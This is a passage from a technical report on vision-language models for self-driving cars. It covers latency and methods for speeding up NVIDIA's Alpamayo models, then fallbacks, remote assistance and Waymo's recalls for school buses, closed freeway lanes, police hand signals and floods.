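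Even these figures are optimistic, because a hazard can appear just after the cameras have taken their images. If the model starts a new plan every P seconds and needs L seconds to finish it, up to P + L seconds can pass before a plan takes the hazard into account. If the model starts each plan when it finishes the last, the maximum delay is 2L seconds. For Alpamayo 1.5 on the workstation processor, that would be 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres.

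### The slowest response

A low average can hide dangerous delays. Suppose a model takes 99 ms in 99 runs out of 100 and a full second in the other. The average is only 108 ms, but about every 11 seconds, a car moving at 50 km/h travels 14 metres before it gets a new plan. If a pedestrian steps out during that second, the new plan may come too late. NVIDIA lists "minimal and predictable latency" among the requirements for language models in cars and robots.

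Computing time varies with the number of reasoning tokens. Jeon and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1 generated between 11 and 20 tokens, but its default limit is 256. On their machine, which produced about ten tokens a second, 20 tokens take two seconds and 256 would take 25. Even at the faster speed in NVIDIA's breakdown, a trace of 256 tokens would raise the total from 99 to 477 ms.

Jeon and colleagues never saw a trace longer than 20 tokens, but a strange scene might still produce one. A lower output limit would cap the delay, but it could also cut the trace off before the model reached a decision. They kept the default limit partly because limiting the output may weaken the reasoning.

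#### What replanning can repair

While the model computes a new trajectory, the car follows the previous one, which in Alpamayo's case covers 6.4 seconds. The new trajectory starts from where the car was when the cameras took their images, so the controller has to skip the part that has already passed. It skips one of the 64 points if the computation takes 99 ms, but 30 if it takes three seconds, and other road users may have done something unexpected in that time.

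Frequent replanning corrects brief errors, such as a small steering error or a sign misread in a single frame. It also lets the car respond, after a delay, when a road worker turns a stop/slow paddle. It cannot recover the distance already travelled, so it doesn't help if someone steps out within the car's stopping distance. It also doesn't correct persistent mistakes. For example, a model that mistakes a waving worker for a pedestrian about to cross may repeat that error ten times a second.

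A slow model can still advise a faster planner, a role in which Jeon and colleagues consider high latency acceptable. To drive the car directly, the model has to be faster, and most ways of speeding it up risk some loss of quality.

### Fewer image tokens

Alpamayo-R1 normally turns an image of 448 by 280 pixels into 160 tokens, so 16 images of that size produce 2,560. One alternative combines the images from all the cameras into a three-dimensional representation that needs 288 tokens for each moment, however many cameras the car has. Another, Flex, compresses images from several cameras and moments together, which removes repetition between frames.

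NVIDIA tested the fixed-size method and Flex with four cameras. The fixed-size method lowered the trajectory error by 3% at 104 tokens per image but raised it by 4% at 45 tokens. Flex lowered the error by 2% with only 8 tokens per image, one-twentieth of the usual number.

These results come from NVIDIA's general test set, so they don't show whether the compressed images keep small details that rarely matter. A worker's paddle may fill only a few pixels, and losing it would hardly change an average over ordinary driving. Reading the input also takes only 17 of the 99 ms in NVIDIA's breakdown, so compressing the images by a factor of 20 would save at most about 16 ms at that stage. Compression would help more with additional cameras or longer video.

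Dropping whole camera views saves more tokens. *LiteVLM* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) filters out irrelevant views, shortens the remaining input and speeds up text generation. Together, these steps made a VLM 2.5 times as fast on DRIVE Thor, NVIDIA's in-car platform. But the filter has to select views before the language model has interpreted the scene. If it drops the rear view, the model cannot detect an ambulance approaching from behind.

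FlashDrive, by Li and colleagues, avoids repeated work. Alpamayo 1.5 receives four frames from each camera, three of which were already in its previous input, so FlashDrive stores the results for those three and processes only the new one. At first this raised the average error of a single plan from 1.72 to 2.04 metres, because the stored results no longer exactly matched the new context. Retraining the trajectory decoder brought the error back down to 1.73 metres. Retraining the vision-language model instead of the decoder raised it to 4.69 metres.

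### Smaller and simpler models

A smaller model does less computing for each token, but in *Alpamayo-R1*, a version with 7 billion parameters had an 11% lower trajectory error than one with half a billion. That comparison used general-purpose language models and a shortened training run. A good small model can still beat a poorer large one, as KE:SAI's 68-million-parameter model did in simulation without generating any text.

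Developers can also keep the same number of parameters but store them less precisely, which is called quantisation. Li and colleagues used 4 bits for each of the VLM's parameters instead of 16. This reduced the memory needed for six trajectories from 31.6 to 18.3 gigabytes and, after their other changes, cut the latency from 176 to 151 ms. The trajectory error hardly changed. They left the trajectory decoder at higher precision because small numerical errors affect it most.

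### Drafting several tokens at once

Normally, the language model runs once for every token it writes. In speculative decoding, a much smaller model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one run. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and drafting continues from there. Speculative decoding suits driving because the reasoning traces are short and formulaic. For example, only a few continuations are likely after "slow down for the".

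Li and colleagues trained a small model to draft eight tokens at a time. The large model accepted 5.6 of them on average. The table compares this with their other methods. Each row except the last adds one method to a version that already had more efficient software. The errors are average distances from the recorded path.

| Change | Time for the affected parts | Error of a single plan | Error of the best of six plans |
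|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient software only | 513 ms in total | 1.67 m | 0.770 m |
| Reuse earlier frames | 229 → 72 ms | 1.70 m | 0.791 m |
| Draft reasoning tokens | 171 → 58 ms | 1.63 m | 0.777 m |
| Reuse results for four of eight decoder steps | 114 → 48 ms | 1.54 m | 0.812 m |
| All three, plus quantisation | 513 → 151 ms | 1.57 m | 0.844 m |

Drafting saved the most time on the reasoning itself and had little effect on accuracy. But its speed depends on how well the small model predicts the text, which may be less predictable in unusual scenes. By a rough calculation, each round of drafting and checking takes about 20 ms. If the large model accepted only one token per round, a 16-token trace would take about 0.33 seconds, nearly twice as long as without drafting. Li and colleagues tested randomly chosen clips, so their average doesn't show how often such slowdowns happen in rare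 scenes.

The full system's error was 10% higher than the original Alpamayo 1.5's for the best of six plans, but 8% lower for a single plan. This may be because its plans vary less, which helps when the most common manoeuvre is right but could hurt when the right one is unusual. In 100 closed-loop simulations, the collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15 and the rate of leaving the road from 0.41 to 0.32, but driving in the wrong lane became more common. With so few runs, some of these differences may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a large loss in quality.

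The faster version still needs 944 ms on Jetson Thor, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 13 metres.

Asking for several plans increases the delay further. By default, Alpamayo 1 writes a separate reasoning trace for each plan. Jeon and colleagues made all the plans share one trace and sped up the trajectory decoder, which reduced the time for six plans from 13.3 to 4.1 seconds. Sharing the trace raised the best-of-six error only from 0.725 to 0.743 metres. However, a single trace gives only one interpretation of the scene, so if it is wrong about the worker's signal, all six plans may start from the same mistake.

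### Reasoning without text

A model can also reason in internal states, which are lists of numbers, without having to put them into words. OneVL does this with six special positions in its input sequence, four for visual information and two for language. It processes them without generating a sentence token by token.

The survey by Tang and colleagues reports that OneVL scored 88.84 on the NAVSIM benchmark and took 4.46 seconds, while a version with written reasoning scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds. OneVL took about a third less time with no loss in score. But 4.46 seconds is still far too long for direct control, and NAVSIM does not test rare scenes.

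People can check less of the reasoning when it stays in internal states. Engineers cannot read these states as they would a sentence, and a safety program cannot search them for a dangerous decision. OneVL can produce a written explanation, but that text does not affect the path, as the previous section described. This loss matters less when the alternative is a written trace, since those often fail to match the path too.

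### Reasoning only when the scene needs it

Most driving is routine, so a model could save time by writing a trace only in difficult scenes. If it does so in a share p of cases, its average latency is

T_average = T_without + p × T_reasoning

With NVIDIA's timings and reasoning in 10% of cases, the average is 29 + 0.1 × 70 = 36 ms. The worst case is still 99 ms and occurs in the scenes that are difficult for the model, so the car needs a computer fast enough to handle them. Reasoning only in some cases saves energy and frees computing capacity for other tasks during the rest of the drive.

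AdaThinkDrive and AutoVLA both reason selectively. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, AdaThinkDrive learns through reinforcement learning to write a reasoning trace only when it is needed, and AutoVLA switches between thinking and acting. AdaThinkDrive scored 90.3 out of 100 on NAVSIM, so selective reasoning is compatible with good planning on that benchmark. It may also improve planning, since Counterfactual VLA planned better when it could choose which plans to criticise than when it had to criticise all of them.

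#### Alpamayo 2 Edge

Alpamayo 2 Edge is meant to run in the car, unlike the earlier Alpamayo models. It appeared in November, in NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). The model has about 2 billion parameters and runs on DRIVE AGX Thor, NVIDIA's in-car computer. It generates Chain of Causation traces only when it classifies them as necessary.

The reported latency from camera images to trajectory is 160 to 190 ms. This range comes from an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, with a warning to verify important information, so it is less certain than the model's size or hardware. It is unclear from the summary whether the range includes a full reasoning trace. If it does, the model is about five times as fast as the accelerated Alpamayo 1.5 on Jetson Thor.

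According to *英伟达博客发声*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, the model processes 22 images from six cameras. The front views reach back two seconds and the side and rear views one second. That is much longer than the 0.4 seconds available to Alpamayo 1 and should make it easier to recognise a wave. In ordinary driving, the model writes a single marker that means the situation is normal, then plans a trajectory as usual without written reasoning.

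NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning in simulation improved the model's closed-loop driving by 48.9%. In 875 AlpaSim scenarios, the model drove an average of 15.15 kilometres between road departures or at-fault incidents. Neither figure shows how much performance the model loses by being small, because neither compares it with its 34-billion-parameter teacher in the same test.

#### Recognising that a scene is unusual

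Reasoning on demand is circular, because the system must recognise that a scene is unusual before it starts reasoning, but the reasoning is meant for scenes that the fast part of the system does not understand. At the roadworks, the network might classify the scene as normal driving because the light is green and the car ahead is moving. It would then write the marker without any reasoning about the worker's paddle.

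According to 雷峰网, NVIDIA has disclosed no separate risk detector for Alpamayo 2 Edge. The model learns from its training data when to write a trace. The labelling process selects and explains moments when the recorded car changed its behaviour. If the remaining frames serve as examples of normal driving, the model may learn to write no trace when the car should continue what it is doing. For example, if the car is waiting at the cones and the light turns green while the paddle still shows STOP, the car should keep waiting, so the recording contains no change to explain.

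Developers can make the trigger more sensitive because, with NVIDIA's timings, an unnecessary trace adds only 70 ms, while skipping a necessary one can mean driving past the paddle. But a lower threshold helps only if the network gives unusual scenes at least slightly higher scores than ordinary ones. The earlier tests of confidence suggest it may not, since the models' confidence was often nearly as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

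A separate anomaly monitor could also trigger the reasoning, and it would probably fail in different cases from the driving model. Based on the earlier rough estimate of how many rare scenes Waymo's fleet encounters, a trigger that missed 5% of them would leave about 85 a day without reasoning.

How much harm that does depends on whether the trace would have improved the plan, and the evidence that it would have is weak. A direct test would run the model twice on the same rare scenes, once forcing it to reason and once letting it choose, and count how often forced reasoning corrects a dangerous plan in scenes where the model would have chosen not to reason. NAVSIM scores and average latencies do not measure this.

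## Fallbacks, remote help and the record on public roads

When a model misinterprets a scene or takes too long to reason about it, other parts of the system can prevent harm. A program can check each trajectory before the car follows it, a simpler planner can take over, or the car can stop or request help from a person. Each of these handles some failures but not others, as Waymo's record on public roads illustrates.

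### Checks on the trajectory

A collision check compares the plan with the predicted positions of other road users. If p(t) is the area the car would occupy at time t, and oᵢ(t) is the predicted area of object i, the program accepts the plan only if

distance(p(t), oᵢ(t)) ≥ m for every object i and every t up to T

Here m is the safety margin and T is the length of the plan. A road-edge check requires p(t) to stay on the drivable area, and a rule check compares the plan with constraints such as speed limits and lane markings.

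These checks catch a path that would hit the cones or the worker, but not a car that has obeyed the wrong instruction. Suppose the open lane at the roadworks is 100 metres long, and the model misreads the STOP side of the paddle as permission to go. The car enters just as another enters from the far end, both at 5 metres per second. They would meet after 10 seconds, but a plan like Alpamayo's covers only 6.4 seconds, so it passes the check. After about 3.6 seconds in the lane, the predicted collision falls within the plan and the check rejects it. Both cars can still stop, but one of them then has to reverse out of the lane.

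A larger margin does not solve this and can rule out every path, including the right one. If the cones leave a lane 3 metres wide and the car is 2 metres wide, the car cannot keep more than half a metre clear on both sides.

Waymo says its validation layer is AI-based and uses techniques that include reinforcement learning. Such a layer can probably judge more situations than a fixed formula, but it can also make its own mistakes.

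### A simpler planner and a safe stop

If the check rejects a plan, or the model produces none, a simpler planner can keep the car in its lane and brake for obstacles. It does not use the reasoning trace, so a pedestrian invented there does not affect it. But it cannot interpret the worker's wave any better than the model can, and at the roadworks it would probably stop at the cones. If it relies on the same object detector as the model, the detector's errors affect both.

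Stopping is the last resort. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they drive themselves without human help within a limited area. A Level 4 system has to manage its own failures and stop safely, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator.

Stopping on a quiet street makes a serious collision less likely, but it also makes the car an obstacle. A car that stops halfway past a row of traffic cones can block traffic in both directions and keep an ambulance from getting through. On a freeway, drivers may come up behind it at over 100 km/h. The car therefore needs to choose a good place to stop, which is difficult if it is stopping because it doesn't understand the scene.

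### Remote assistance

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. This is a sensible way to deal with a hand signal that the software can't interpret. But the person can make mistakes, including overruling the car when its decision was correct.

That happened in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave that answer.

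One remedy would be to let a single answer make the car more cautious but require a second confirmation before the car overrides a detected stop signal. The car would then wait longer whenever its detection was wrong.

Staff numbers also limit remote help. The average number of agents busy at once is the number of requests per hour times the hours each request takes. If 1,000 cars each need help once every ten hours and each request takes 30 seconds, there are 100 requests an hour, which keep less than one agent busy on average. If each car needs help every ten minutes, there are 6,000 requests an hour, and the company needs at least 50 agents.

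A power cut can cause such a jump, because every car in the area meets dark traffic lights at the same time. A power cut in December 2025 put out the traffic lights in a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but many requested confirmation from remote staff first. The answers were delayed, and the stationary cars added to the congestion.

### Waymo's recalls

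US companies have to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about safety defects and how they will fix them. For Waymo, which owns its cars, a recall usually means a software update rather than a trip to a garage. The table lists Waymo's recalls since May 2025 that concern unusual scenes or obstacles.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | Software update |
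| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drives on while a school bus is still showing its stop signals | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slows but does not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads | At first, a ban on driving where such floods are likely |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Enters freeway construction zones at speed | Software update and changes to operations |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enters closed freeway lanes and keeps driving | No freeway driving; software fix still in development |
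| November 2026 | 4,488 | Does not stay stopped after an officer's hand signal | Software update |

Waymo's May 2025 recall followed 16 collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which caused injuries, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. The recalled software predated November 2024 (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025)).

It is not publicly known whether a language model contributed to any of the events below. Waymo's system includes a VLM, which may have contributed to some of them, but neither the recall filings nor the news reports mention one.

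#### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on. The company explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had one behaviour for waiting at a stopped school bus and another for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, which include buses. The two worked together until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes registered a waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it out of the way.

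The car recognised the bus, so in the terms used earlier for scene types, this is a wrong rule and not a missed cue. Waymo wrote that the system "reasoned that it should proceed", but that doesn't mean it reasoned in words. A change to the prediction software caused the fault.

The first known event took place on September 22, and every affected car had the new software by November 17. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions. The company believed the updated cars did better than human drivers in these situations. But Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had told it of software updates (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

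In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked. Reuters reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents fell between November and March, or if cars passed buses without getting citations.

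Some of these later cases may have a different cause. On January 12, the car waited properly until a person gave it the wrong answer, and no change to the driving software's priorities would have prevented that error. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

#### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A collision check can't correct the second problem, because a car that swerves away from a hazard through a gap in the cones may keep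 a safe distance from everything around it and still end up where people are working.

Waymo stopped freeway trips, updated the software in June and resumed the trips on June 25. The new version was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow the car when it detected a possible one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made more remote help available.

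The problem returned in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" and citing repeated entries into zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The ban remains until Waymo shows that it has effectively fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in all its markets, the second time that year it had done so in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

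The department noted that these incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed May 18 (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026)). That timing supports the concern, raised at the start of the report, that fixing one variant of a scene leaves others unfixed. It does not prove it, because Waymo has not published how many closed lanes its cars passed correctly before and after the update.

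#### Police officers

One of the incidents behind the ban involved a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. On November 6, a Waymo car tried to overtake the police and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused when first encountering a traffic break, but slowing down and staying behind the police because an officer swerving with lights on obviously doesn't want anyone to pass.

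Proponents expect language models to contribute this kind of general knowledge. Waymo's VLM may have missed the manoeuvre, or it may have recognised it without changing the trajectory. The published facts fit both failures, which need different fixes.

The second recall of November 2026 concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. According to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report on the NHTSA notice, the cars could stop for an officer's signal but then fail to stay stopped. The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Waymo finished updating the software on November 6.

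The car therefore had to read the gesture and then remember the instruction while it could not see the person who gave it, as a driver at the roadworks has to keep waiting when a truck hides the paddle. None of the gesture tests described earlier measured this kind of memory.

#### Floods and emergency scenes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The mistake resembles that of the VLMs that recognised floodwater almost every time but often misjudged the risk, although the filing gives no indication that a VLM made the decision.

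Waymo first responded by using weather information and map changes to keep its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely. This works for hazards a company can forecast, but not for a traffic break, which isn't on any map.

There is less evidence about emergency scenes. In February 2026, a Waymo car with a passenger drove past police vehicles in Atlanta and stopped in the middle of an armed standoff, where an officer had to disengage it, according to Rallies' *Waymo Robotaxi Stalls in Police Standoff After Recall of 2,000 Vehicles*. The article, from an investors' news feed, gets the size of the recall wrong, so its other details may also be wrong.

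Federal investigators are also examining a Waymo robotaxi's collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. The child had stepped into the street during the morning drop-off and suffered minor injuries (KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). Children are common near schools, but the case raises the earlier question of how much a car should slow down for someone it cannot yet see.

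### Tesla and the bollards

A video from August 2026 shows a Tesla robotaxi in Austin turning right into a corner closed off with bollards to protect pedestrians. The car waited for several seconds, then tried to squeeze out between two bollards and hit them (CarScoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards*). Street images show the bollards had been there since at least February 2024.

The wait suggests that the software had detected a problem. Staying put and requesting help would have been safer, and a collision check with accurate positions should have rejected the path between the bollards. It is not publicly known whether Tesla's car has such a check or whether a language model was involved in the decision. The video also doesn't show how often such incidents happen.

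The bollards were old enough to appear on a detailed map, which would probably have helped. Waymo uses such maps so that the car's computer can focus on what has changed, such as a temporary stop sign. Maps are less useful at roadworks that began the same day.

### Failures in proportion

These incidents are rare compared with the distance Waymo's cars cover. At its spring 2026 pace of about 557,000 miles a day, the fleet would have driven some 22 million miles in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, or about two million miles for each of the 11 incidents in closed lanes.

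That figure understates the problem because most of those miles were probably not on freeways, and only a few went past a closed lane. A better measure would be the number of incidents per closure encountered. Failure rates also matter more as a fleet grows. At the same rate, five times as many cars would have more than one such incident a day.

Waymo's crash figures are much better. Besides the 82% reduction in injury crashes mentioned at the start, the company reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (cited by Rivers). Earlier figures showed reductions of 80% and 91%, and of 92% for crashes with pedestrians (BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*). Waymo made these comparisons itself, but the gap is large enough that moderate errors in the method would not remove it.

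The crash figures don't include every failure that can lead to a recall, since a car that enters a construction zone without hitting anyone doesn't affect the injury rate. The absence of collisions in the 11 incidents also doesn't prove that they were harmless. If each had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 11 (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The real risk is probably much lower, since the cars still avoid obstacles they detect, but 11 cases are too few to establish that.

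Human drivers also break these rules. Five other vehicles passed the school bus in Austin on January 12, four of them before the Waymo car did. But a fleet's mistakes are correlated, unlike those of individual drivers. Seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes on the same day because they all ran the same software. For the same reason, one good update corrects all of them.

To find faults early, Waymo uses an automated "Critic" that searches for bad driving in the millions of miles its cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. The company also favours closed-loop simulation. These methods can find a known kind of mistake quickly, and Waymo identified the school-bus fault through its own monitoring. But they evidently did not cover enough variants of a closed freeway lane, because the June update failed to fix the problem.

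### Reasoning models in customers' vehicles

Few companies say that a language model helps drive members of the public, and the evidence they publish doesn't isolate the model's contribution.

| Company | Role of the model | In service? | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | VLM advises the network that plans the path | Yes, in driverless taxis | Crash rates for the whole system |
| Li Auto | VLM advises a faster planner | Yes, in driver-assistance systems since 2024 | Mostly open-loop scores for DriveVLM |
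| PlusAI | VLM advises a faster planner | No; shadow mode, with commercial use planned for 2027 | No performance figures |
| NVIDIA | Alpamayo 2 Edge plans the path and sometimes writes a trace | First production cars expected around the turn of the year | Simulated drives |

Tesla also carries passengers in robotaxis, but a large end-to-end network like Tesla's does not have to contain a language model or reason in words.

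Waymo has the most driverless experience of the four. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that it has service in 15 US cities. Waymo gives an officer's hand signals at a collision site as an example of what its VLM is for, and a recall three months later concerned hand signals. The recall doesn't mean that the VLM failed, because the software may have ignored correct advice, or the VLM may have prevented many other mistakes that nobody heard about.

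Waymo could answer much of this from its own logs. For each of the 11 closed-lane incidents, it could report whether the VLM recognised the closure and whether the VLM's output changed the planned path. It could also take a sample of successful drives past closed lanes, replay them in simulation without the VLM's output, and count how many fail.
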